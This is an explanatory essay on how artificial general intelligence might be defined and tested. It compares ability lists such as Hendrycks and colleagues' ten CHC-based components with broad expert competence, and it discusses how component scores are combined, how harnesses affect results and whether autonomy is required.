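# Criteria for artificial general intelligence: lists of abilities or breadth of expert competence

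## What a criterion for general intelligence has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system whose competence is general rather than confined to one kind of task. People disagree about what else the term requires. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, CEO of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". As the AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Anyone checking the claim must first supply these, and the people who do so disagree.

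### Narrow and general systems

A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more accurately than any person, but it does nothing else. The first large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, wrote clumsily and made many mistakes, yet the same program would attempt a poem, a translation or a question about chemistry. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), contrasts the superhuman but narrow calculator with the barely articulate but general language model to separate skill from breadth, which the word "intelligence" conflates.

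Level of performance and generality are therefore separate dimensions, and a system can be high on one and low on the other. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, arranges the two dimensions in a grid. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people on a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level of performance. The examples below are from the 2023 paper, so the last column does not cover current systems.

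| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing tasks through a website, as on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none |
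| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the grammar checker Grammarly | none |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question: a system's English prose competes only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes "Competent" a good deal harder to reach than "average person" would be. (The calculator sits at level 0 because Morris and colleagues do not count it as AI at all, however well it multiplies.)

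The grid makes it easier to see that some disagreements are more about what "AGI" means than about what machines can do. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day were already AGI because they had generality, the property that mattered. Morris and colleagues answered that generality has to come with adequate performance, and that a model that writes code or does mathematics but isn't reliably correct is not yet AGI. The two sides hardly differ about what those models could do. Agüera y Arcas complains to Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, which defines the term by performance rather than generality.

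General systems also tend to perform well on some tasks and fail at others that people find no harder, a pattern often called jaggedness. Morris and colleagues judged the models of 2023 competent at short essays and simple coding but only "emerging" at mathematics and factual accuracy. They based such a model's overall rating on the level it reached on most tasks, but a different rule could give a different rating.

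### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories and automated armies would set off an arms race that no one could stop. He used the term for the AI that could run them, by which he meant "AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". These systems would also reason with general knowledge and be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or modelled on the brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

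The researchers who made the term popular did not know of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on AI with broad, human-level abilities. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. He asked friends by email, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not much like it but liked the alternatives less, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

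The new name was a criticism of the field. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought their colleagues had lost sight of broadly capable machines while teaching computers to master single games. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took the name as an insult to everybody else, and an unfair one, since much of the "narrow" work later helped advance the whole field.

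The early definitions were loose. Legg and Goertzel described a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, which, as Morris and colleagues note, leaves open which tasks and which people. Gubrud's definition does not specify how well the machine must perform. Goertzel himself concedes that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of it, and their own mathematical measure still had to be turned into a practical test. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, telling Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in machines or in people, because different abilities can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. Her point counts against any single scale of intelligence,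 but counts less against Goertzel's fallback claim that some systems have more generality than others.

This looseness mattered little while no machine was close to general intelligence. It began to matter when companies made AGI their stated goal. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AGI*, a note by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek among the companies that have said they intend to build it.

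Robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell observes that common definitions of AGI dropped the physical world, narrowing first to cognitive tasks and then to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Gubrud's mine manager and pilot would have had to do more than that. Meanwhile, the bar for mental work rose. METR uses "AGI" for AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months, which is far more than Legg and Goertzel asked for.

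### Definition, criterion and test

Part of the confusion comes from treating definitions, criteria and tests as the same thing. A definition is a statement of what AGI is, a criterion is the standard a system must meet to count as AGI, and a test is a procedure for finding out whether a given system meets that standard. "A machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do" is a definition. "At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks" is closer to a criterion, because it includes a level of performance and a group of people to measure against. It is still not a test, because nobody can give a machine "most cognitive tasks" to do.

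A test can also exist without an agreed definition behind it, and people then argue over what a pass means. One example is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers.

Morris and colleagues do not propose a benchmark, and they acknowledge that their framework leaves open which tasks make up generality, what share of them a system must master, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, are required. A usable criterion has to settle these questions and specify whom a system is compared with, such as a median adult, a well-educated adult or the best expert in each field.

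A criterion also needs a rule for combining many separate results into one verdict. A hypothetical system that scores 90 out of 100 in nine fields and 10 in the tenth has an average of 82, which seems like a comfortable pass, but it fails under a rule that requires at least 50 in every field. We should expect different rules to give different verdicts like this when a system's scores are uneven.

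OpenAI's short definition leaves much undecided. "Most" might mean most occupations, most working hours or most wages, and "outperform humans" does not specify which humans. Morris and colleagues add that a system produces economic value only when someone uses it, which law or custom may prevent. They prefer to judge a system by what it can do rather than by how its owners have used it.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

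Much of the argument over criteria depends on the distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for something if that thing cannot occur without it, and sufficient if it guarantees that thing. If a driving licence requires both a written test and a road test, passing the written test is necessary but not sufficient for getting the licence. In an exam with a pass mark of 60 per cent, a perfect score is sufficient for passing but not necessary.

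Mastery of chess, which once seemed to be a mark of general intelligence, is neither sufficient nor necessary for it. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing except play chess, and millions of generally intelligent people cannot play at all.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, proposed five tasks for judging whether a machine is generally intelligent: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking competently in an arbitrary kitchen, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues reply that failing some of these tasks may show that a system is not AGI, but that it is unclear whether passing them would be enough. Failing may not rule out AGI either, since very few people could write that program, and the kitchen task excludes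 any system without a body, however capable it is otherwise. Morris and colleagues say that the ability to do physical tasks adds to a system's generality but is not a prerequisite for AGI. They do count learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help as prerequisites.

A criterion for general intelligence can fail in two ways. If a system meets it but still cannot do ordinary things that people do, the criterion is not sufficient. If an ordinary person, whom everyone accepts as generally intelligent, does not meet it, some part of it is not necessary. The second failure is easy to check for, and proposals often have it. A criterion that requires the level of the best expert in every field fails this way because no human has ever reached that level. Meeting such a criterion may safely be sufficient for AGI, but it cannot be necessary unless AGI means something more than the generality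 that people have.

Proving that a system qualifies is also much harder than proving that it does not. Morris and colleagues say that ruling a system out only requires finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. Ruling it in requires testing it on a broad and growing set of tasks, until any remaining failures are too odd to matter in practice. They expect the required pass rate to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, since individual people are uneven as well. This is hard to reconcile with their test for ruling a system out, under which failing any ordinary task could disqualify it. If some failures are allowed, someone has to specify which ones.

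### Models, agents, harnesses and benchmarks

It also matters whether a criterion is applied to a model or an agent. A model is a trained program that takes in text or images and produces an output. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, usually by operating software, instead of giving one answer. Engineers turn a model into an agent by adding a harness, which is software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions during a task. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

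The harness can change a result drastically. In the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, an agent explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal and how to reach it without written instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. According to the AGI Society, the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone who says that Astra passes or fails has to specify the harness and say whether the memory it provides counts as the machine's competence or its engineers'. The same question arises for the people a machine is compared with. Morris and colleagues leave open whether those people may use tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task.

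### Three positions

People trying to fill the gap that Huang and Brockman left have mostly taken one of three approaches. Some write an ability list, which names separate abilities or tasks, and count a system as AGI when it has all, or enough, of them. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky did much the same in 1970 when he predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Others ask for broad expert competence, meaning that a system performs as well as skilled people across many professional or academic fields, so no single ability is decisive. A third group wants to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills and how reliably it performs, and objects that the other two approaches count skills it already has. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, sets the highest standard for learning. He tells Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far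 less than a person has, and would learn much better.

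## The case for a list of abilities

A list of abilities breaks the question of whether a machine can do "most cognitive tasks", which is too large to test, into smaller questions that other people can check. For example, anyone can test a system's memory by reading it a telephone number and asking for it two days later. The results also show where a system falls short, so engineers know what to work on next. Two people who disagree about whether a system is AGI can find out whether they really disagree about a particular ability, such as its memory or eyesight.

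Lists can also keep the standard within human reach. The items can be things ordinary people do, such as following the plot of a film, so a machine doesn't have to match the best chemist and the best lawyer to pass. Writing the items down in advance also makes it harder to change the standard afterwards. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) complain that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as machines master mathematics, art and other things people once thought required human intellect.

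How much of this a real list delivers depends on how its author words the items, marks them and adds up the marks.

### A list of four abilities

In February 2026, about two weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, the post *AGI is Here* appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong. Its author, Gordon, writes code with such models every day and describes himself as a 25-year veteran of the AGI debate. He asked what he would have expected of AGI back in 2018, before the early language model GPT-2, and listed four abilities. The system should be able to think, including reasoning about things new to it; to plan; to achieve goals, including intermediate goals it sets for itself; and to be flexible enough to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do.

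Gordon found it hard to deny that both models could think, plan and achieve goals. Only their flexibility seemed open to debate, because he can make a peanut butter sandwich and they cannot. He attributed this to the harness rather than the models, and was confident that with a few weeks and some advances in robotics, the same models could make one, though perhaps with an absurd amount of computation.

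He called this "minimum viable AGI", meaning AI just general enough for the label to start making sense. He did not claim that it was the AGI people had imagined, which would keep learning as it went along, perceive the world fully and have a robot body. He thought earlier models such as Opus 4 and GPT-5 had been worse on all four counts, which had made it easier to dismiss anyone who called them AGI.

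Several commenters denied that the models were as flexible as Gordon thought. One said that he mostly used them for coding, which their makers had designed them to do, and that their competence fell off steeply elsewhere. Another had watched Opus 4 plan well in code and then get confused in situations only slightly outside its usual range, and would bet against Opus 4.6 being good enough outside code and mathematics. This commenter thought the telling failure was in abstract work with poor feedback, where nobody soon finds out whether an answer was right, rather than the sandwich. Neither side offered evidence for these factual claims beyond its own experience with the models. A reader also complained that Gordon had given no examples of the thinking, planning and goal-seeking, and he replied that most people could see them for themselves.

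A different objection was that the term "general" exists only in contrast to narrow AI, which does some things as well as a human and not others, so AGI "can't have exceptions". The commenter who raised it suggested a strict test in which a system has to beat half of the human participants at every computer task that testers can define. Someone replied that a system would in practice fail at a few unimportant things and that people would be tempted to call it mostly AGI anyway. A more serious problem is that nearly every human would fail the test, because hardly anyone is above the median at every task.

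Neither objection addresses the vagueness of Gordon's list. He does not say how novel the reasoning must be, how long the plans must be or what share of human tasks counts as "most", so two careful people could watch the same model do the same work and disagree about all four items. Such a list is easy to remember and argue about, but it can't be checked item by item, as it was supposed to be.

### A well-educated adult in ten parts

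Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, and 32 co-authors try to supply the missing detail. The group includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a specialist in intelligence testing. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning both breadth and depth.

Hendrycks and colleagues divide this adult's abilities according to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. For more than a century, psychologists have given people many kinds of test and used factor analysis to find groups of scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well on one vocabulary test tend to do well on others, but less reliably on puzzles about rotating shapes, this suggests that one ability underlies the vocabulary tests and another underlies the puzzles. The theory arranges the results in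 a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human cognition and say that almost all the major individual intelligence tests now follow it, though they also direct readers to its critics.

One of the best arguments for the list is that its categories come from research on people, most of it done long before modern language models existed. Nobody can say that they were invented to make today's machines look good or bad.

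They derive ten components from the theory's broad abilities and give each 10 per cent of the total. The table shows a sample task for each component and the points that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) earned.

| Component (10 points each) | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say whether a sandwich takes longer to make than a loaf takes to bake | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
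| Mathematics | work out the chance that an airline has overbooked a flight | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | say whether a shopper is likely to know that the crisps in the can she picked up are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | repeat a spoken sentence in a deeper voice, as a question | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recite a limerick after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
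| Long-term memory retrieval | describe Napoleon's strategy in South Africa (he never fought there) | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | pick the flat pattern that cannot fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each component has smaller parts with their own marking rules. Science, for example, is worth two points. A system earns one point for proficiency in physics, chemistry or biology, and two for proficiency in any two of them. A top grade in the Advanced Placement exams that American pupils take for university credit counts as proficiency. Induction, the ability to find the rule behind a pattern, is worth four points. Testers use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which a grid of shapes follows a rule and one shape is missing,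 and present them once in words and once as pictures. For each version, a system gets one point if it does at least as well as the median person and two if it reaches the 90th percentile. The puzzle sets are private so that no company can train a model on them.

For some other parts, a benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient. The two points for visual reasoning require more than 80 per cent on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests reading the hands of a clock. Many parts have only a description and some examples, and the authors leave people to grade systems themselves and judge whether other people's grading is reasonable. They argue that companies can train on a fixed set of questions, while a description lets testers write new ones and use the best tests available at the time. As a result, a difference of a few points between two systems may come from the graders.

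The standard is also higher than the phrase "ordinary people" suggests. A pupil with the top Advanced Placement grade is often at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who take the exam. Full marks require solving competition problems in algebra and working with functions of several variables in calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100 describes a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which is much more than having a degree.

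Three of the ten points for vision are for producing pictures and short videos, such as a grizzly bear catching a fish. No unaided person can make a video, and the authors concede that even complicated images often require tools. They include the task because they consider turning ideas into images an important part of intelligence today. But nobody says a person lacks general intelligence because she can't produce a video, so this ability is not necessary for generality. An advantage of a list is that users can remove a bad item and keep the rest.

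### What GPT-5 gained and what it still lacked

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning account for 13 of these points, and vision and hearing, in which GPT-4 had scored zero, account for another 10. Scores for long-term storage, long-term retrieval and speed did not improve. Even in reasoning, where it improved most, GPT-5 earned only half the points for induction and none for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes.

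These scores are about a year old. The project page that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues keep for *A Definition of AGI* lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still uses the figures from the original paper. The score of 57 is for a 2025 model, so it neither supports nor refutes Gordon's claim about Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3.

The most striking result is that both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. A tester gives the system several faces with names, a 3,000-word story, a made-up cipher or a preference such as always using the Oxford comma, and asks about it after 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experience. The test must take place in a new session, with external tools switched off.

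This is because a language model learns during training, and the numbers that store what it has learned normally stay fixed afterwards. During a session it can also use the text in its context window, which is the amount it can take in at one time, but none of that text carries over to the next session unless something outside the model saves it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the result to amnesia, because the model has to learn the user's situation again each time.

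Users may not notice the gap, because engineers work around it. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a system's strengths make up for its weaknesses and make it seem more general than it is. For example, a model with a long context window can reread an entire large program each day instead of remembering it. Hendrycks and colleagues object that rereading is expensive, can overload the model's attention and does not work for tasks that build up context over days or weeks.

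Their other example is a model that uses a search engine to look facts up. It makes fewer mistakes, but searching hides two problems. The model cannot reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no store of its own experience that it can update. Without search, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both made things up too often to earn any of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which require an error rate below 5 per cent on a benchmark of short factual questions.

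A workaround may not be a defect, since people also keep diaries and look things up. One commenter on *AGI is Here* suspected that agents already have weak but adequate continual learning, since they can update their own notes and skill files and work in groups. Another thought that searching and summarising "only get you so far", and that running out of context was probably one of the main reasons models could not work alone on tasks that would take a human more than about 12 hours.

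The two commenters could settle much of this by running the test. If a system with a notes file can recite the limerick a week later and still uses the Oxford comma without a reminder, it has done what the item requires. Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools, such as internet search, but it isn't obvious whether a notes file that the harness saves between sessions is a tool or a memory.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) present their own list of abilities and prefer to test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They care how well the system keeps track of information over time, not what mechanism it uses. They admit that this has awkward results, since a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching once the system can go online. At a minimum, they would give the people in the comparison group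 the same tools.

### Turning ten scores into one verdict

Suppose a lopsided system scores 100 on nine items and 0 on the tenth, and an even system scores 90 on all ten. Both average 90, so a rule based on the average cannot separate them. A count of passes can, but the winner depends on the pass mark. At a mark of 80, the even system passes ten items and the lopsided one passes nine. At 95, the lopsided system still passes nine, but the even one passes none. If a system must pass every item, the even system qualifies at a mark of 80, while the lopsided one fails at any mark above zero.

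The table applies these rules to the two invented systems and to the component scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, converted to percentages.

| Combination rule | Lopsided system | Even system | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 90 | 90 | 27 | 57 |
| Items at 50 or above | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Items at 80 or above | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Items at 95 or above | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
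| Every item at 80 or above | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Every item at 95 or above | fail | fail | fail | fail |

GPT-5's average score put it more than halfway to AGI. With a pass mark of 80, it passed three of the ten components: general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. If a system must pass every component, GPT-5 was no closer than GPT-4, because both scored zero on memory storage. That rule may be right for deciding whether a system is AGI, but it is nearly useless for tracking progress, because a system can improve enormously on nine components without changing the result.

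Hendrycks and colleagues publish an average score, and they say that a score of 100 signifies AGI. A system can average 100 only by getting full marks on everything, so their verdict depends on passing every item. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also reads the definition as requiring parity with the well-educated adult across the whole profile, which the systems tested did not have.

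The average can mislead only below 100, where it is used to measure how far a system is from general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the lopsided system above, which scores 90 overall but 0 for memory storage. It would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do, so they recommend publishing every component score alongside the total. They also compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest components, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the component scores.

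Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes to replace the average altogether. The objection is that an average lets strength in one ability compensate for complete failure in another, whereas general intelligence requires adequate competence in all the essential ones. Fourati's alternative is the generalised mean, which has an adjustable exponent *p*:

M(*p*) = ((s₁^*p* + s₂^*p* + … + sₙ^*p*) / n)^(1/*p*)

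It is calculated by raising each of the *n* scores to the power *p*, averaging them and taking the *p*-th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* gets smaller, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined when *p* is 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, which is the *n*-th root of the product of the scores. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest score. For a system with two scores, 100 and 25, the ordinary average is 62.5, the geometric mean 50, the harmonic mean 40 and the lowest score 25.

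Any single exponent would be arbitrary, so Fourati calculates the mean for every exponent from −1 to 1 and averages the results. On this measure GPT-5 gets 24 per cent and GPT-4 gets 7. (The comparable averages in Fourati's paper are 58 and 27; the current version of *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-5 57.) Fourati also applied the method to four other models' results on 17 benchmarks, including those of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and found that models with similar averages could differ sharply once uneven scores were penalised.

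Fourati offers two benchmark results as evidence that the stricter figures are more accurate, since both are closer to the new measure than to the average. GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on a hard set of reasoning tasks. This is weak support, because there are only two matches, each on a different benchmark, and solving 18 per cent of a set of puzzles doesn't mean a model is 18 per cent of the way to general intelligence.

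A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Replacing each zero with 1 per cent instead would give about 39. A test made up of a few one-point tasks can't distinguish a true ability of 0 from one of 1 per cent, so the exact figure of 24 doesn't deserve much weight either.

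Fourati's general approach is easier to defend than the exact numbers. In one simulation, GPT-5's score for memory storage rises from 0 to 30 and nothing else changes. The ordinary average gains three points, while the geometric mean rises from 16 to the mid-fifties. If the lack of memory storage really does hold the whole system back, this improvement should raise the overall score by more than three points.

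But some zeros matter less than others. A person blind from birth would score zero for visual processing, so she would have no general intelligence under either a geometric mean or a rule that requires every item, and nobody believes that. The plain average is more sensible, since she would lose only the points for vision. A good rule would have to specify which abilities are indispensable. Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another and that a severe imbalance among them is associated with impairment, but this argument is stronger for memory than for sight.

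The results of strict rules also depend on how finely the list is divided. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean inside the reasoning component, GPT-5's score falls from 70 to 19 because it scored zero on adaptation, a part worth one point in a hundred. Any person or machine will score zero on some part if the abilities are divided finely enough.

### Who chooses the items and the weights

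Using an established theory still requires choices. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a standard listing of the theory's broad abilities has 16 entries, including smell, touch and several kinds of bodily movement and coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. This decision is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theory.

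Small changes to the list affect the result. In the list of 16 abilities, long-term storage and retrieval are one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two components. Merging them and averaging the resulting nine components would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 61 per cent. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the three components most like school subjects, were left out instead, the score would fall to 40 per cent.

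Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the components equally to favour breadth, and because they do not know which abilities matter most in a machine. On-the-spot reasoning predicts how well people do on other cognitive tests, but the researchers see no guarantee that it does so for AI. They accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Although the components have equal weights, some of the equivalences within them are odd. Planning a sequence of actions is worth one point in a hundred, the same as recognising letters and counting the r's in "raspberry", while speed is worth ten points.

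Other researchers have started from the same theory but weighted its abilities very differently. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) both give half the total to a single category of sensory and motor abilities and divide the other half equally among the cognitive ones. A system with perfect cognitive abilities but no senses or body would get 50 per cent. Both papers assess how faithfully a program reproduces human cognition, so giving the body a larger share makes sense. Someone who wants to know whether a machine could do office work would probably give the body no weight.

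The more uneven a system's scores are, the more its weighted average depends on the weights, and these models have very uneven scores. GPT-5's range from 0 to 100, so its average could fall anywhere between the two. The weights matter less for people, because those who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others, so most reasonable weightings rank them in roughly the same order.

Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not calculating a total. Their list also draws on psychology and neuroscience and has ten entries, but not the same ten. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control that thinking. Executive functions include planning and switching flexibly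 between ideas. The other two entries, problem solving and social cognition, depend on how well a system uses several faculties together.

This list gives less prominence to much of what earned GPT-5 its points. General knowledge is part of memory, reading comprehension is part of perception, and mathematics has no entry of its own. Planning moves up from a one-point item to a main example of an executive function. Speed is not among the ten abilities, partly because it depends on hardware, but the paper recommends measuring it separately.

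Burnell and colleagues compare the machine with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma, and who do the same tasks under the same conditions. A system's score for each faculty is the percentage of these people that it outperforms. They describe three profiles. A system below the median on one or more faculties will probably struggle with some ordinary situations. One above the median on all ten should do well in many situations. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want more scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because a sample never covers everything people can do.

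This answers some of the complaints about Hendrycks and colleagues' list. The standard is based on what a sample of people can do rather than on a judgment of what an educated person should manage, and a reader can see every weakness. But it lacks results. The paper's three profiles are hypothetical, and according to the paper, existing tests leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google launched the framework in March 2026, Burnell and Kelly (2026) used their post *Measuring progress toward AGI* to announce a public competition to build the missing tests.

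The two lists overlap more than their headings suggest. Both include reasoning, perception and memory, and a system that retained nothing from one day to the next would score lower on both. Their differences, such as those over attention and school knowledge, are at least specific, and testing the same model on both lists could show whether they change the conclusion.

### Whether the parts work together

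A system could get a perfect score on a good list of abilities and still be bad at combining them. For example, an agent might pass separate tests of planning a two-week trip, remembering a customer's preferences and reading a chart. In charge of a small project, the same agent might never notice that this morning's chart has made last week's plan obsolete, because it does not use one ability to correct another at the right moment.

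Hendrycks and colleagues recognize that abilities depend on each other, and some of their items test several at once, such as understanding a film, which takes hearing, vision and working memory, and answering questions about what another person believes, which takes general knowledge and reasoning. Burnell and colleagues go further and give problem solving and social cognition their own entries. But they say that testing faculties cannot replace testing a system on the work it will do, and that researchers have not yet shown how weakness in a given faculty affects performance outside the test.

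Psychologists have long experience of what a person's good score on such tests predicts. Using a machine's score to make predictions requires separate evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes this point by distinguishing a score that describes performance on a test from one that predicts performance elsewhere.

A defender of lists could add coordination as another item. But testers can only measure coordination by setting tasks that need it, and the more realistic those tasks are, the more the list becomes a sample of whole jobs. The defender could also make the more modest claim that the items are necessary, even if they are not sufficient. This claim is plausible for memory, because a system that cannot retain anything from one day to the next lacks something that nearly every competent adult relies on, however well it does elsewhere. It is less plausible for drawing,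 musical judgement or fast reactions.

In every test described here, a person starts the work by setting a task, and the system responds. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the well-educated-adult definition does not specify whether performing well on request is enough.

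## Whether tool use and fast response are required

Some ability lists require a system to use tools without instruction, because a system that performs well may still need somebody to make a request and supply the right tools. Some of these lists also require it to answer quickly.

### Three kinds of autonomy

"Autonomous tool use" can mean using a tool when told to, choosing which tools to use, or setting one's own goals. Suppose a woman has a box of receipts from a work trip. In the first sense, she opens a spreadsheet and asks the system to add up a column, and it does. In the second, she asks what her employer owes her, and the system decides to open the spreadsheet and look up an exchange rate. In the third, the system sees the receipts and the deadline for claims and starts work before she asks.

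Using a tool when told is the easiest of these abilities. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to test agents, describes a five-level hierarchy with correct tool use at the bottom, below planning, adapting when an approach fails, keeping track of the situation and common sense. A ten-line script can call a calculator, so this ability is not sufficient for general intelligence.

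Choosing a tool takes more judgement, because the system has to recognise what it can't do reliably on its own. One measure that Lassiter and Bent describe counts a response as correct if the system calls exactly the right tools with the right inputs, or calls none when it needs none. Another, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives one point for each best use of a tool, subtracts one for each misuse and half a point each time the system ignores a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. If a system has ten opportunities and uses tools well in six, misuses one and ignores a better tool in three, it scores (6 − 1 − 1.5) / 10, or 0.35. Both measures require someone to know the right tool in advance, which is easy when the task is to check a calendar but much harder in open-ended research.

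The case for requiring autonomy is that people rarely solve hard problems in their heads alone. They write things down, take measurements and build new instruments when the old ones aren't good enough. An engineer who could do any calculation in her head but never thought to measure the bridge would be a bad engineer. If a person always has to pick the tool for a machine, that person is doing part of the problem-solving. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous", and a system that needs constant direction would be a poor substitute for a worker, since someone would have to be paid to direct it.

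This is a good argument for requiring a system to choose tools and set intermediate goals, but a weaker one for requiring it to choose its final goals. An accountant isn't less intelligent because she only works on what her clients bring her. Someone who can't handle tools because of paralysis doesn't lose her general intelligence either. She can still tell a nurse what to fetch and why, and this judgement is more plausibly a necessary condition than the physical use of tools.

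Even unprompted tool use is not sufficient for AGI. New Caledonian crows make hooks out of twigs to pull grubs from holes without being told to, and a thermostat can run a boiler for years without further instructions, but neither has the breadth that AGI requires.

### The Oracle of Delphi

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. They deny that autonomy is part of intelligence, and compare a system that only answers questions to the Oracle of Delphi, the priestess ancient Greeks consulted for prophecies. An oracle that answered every question correctly but never spoke first would lack initiative, but it would be strange to call it unintelligent.

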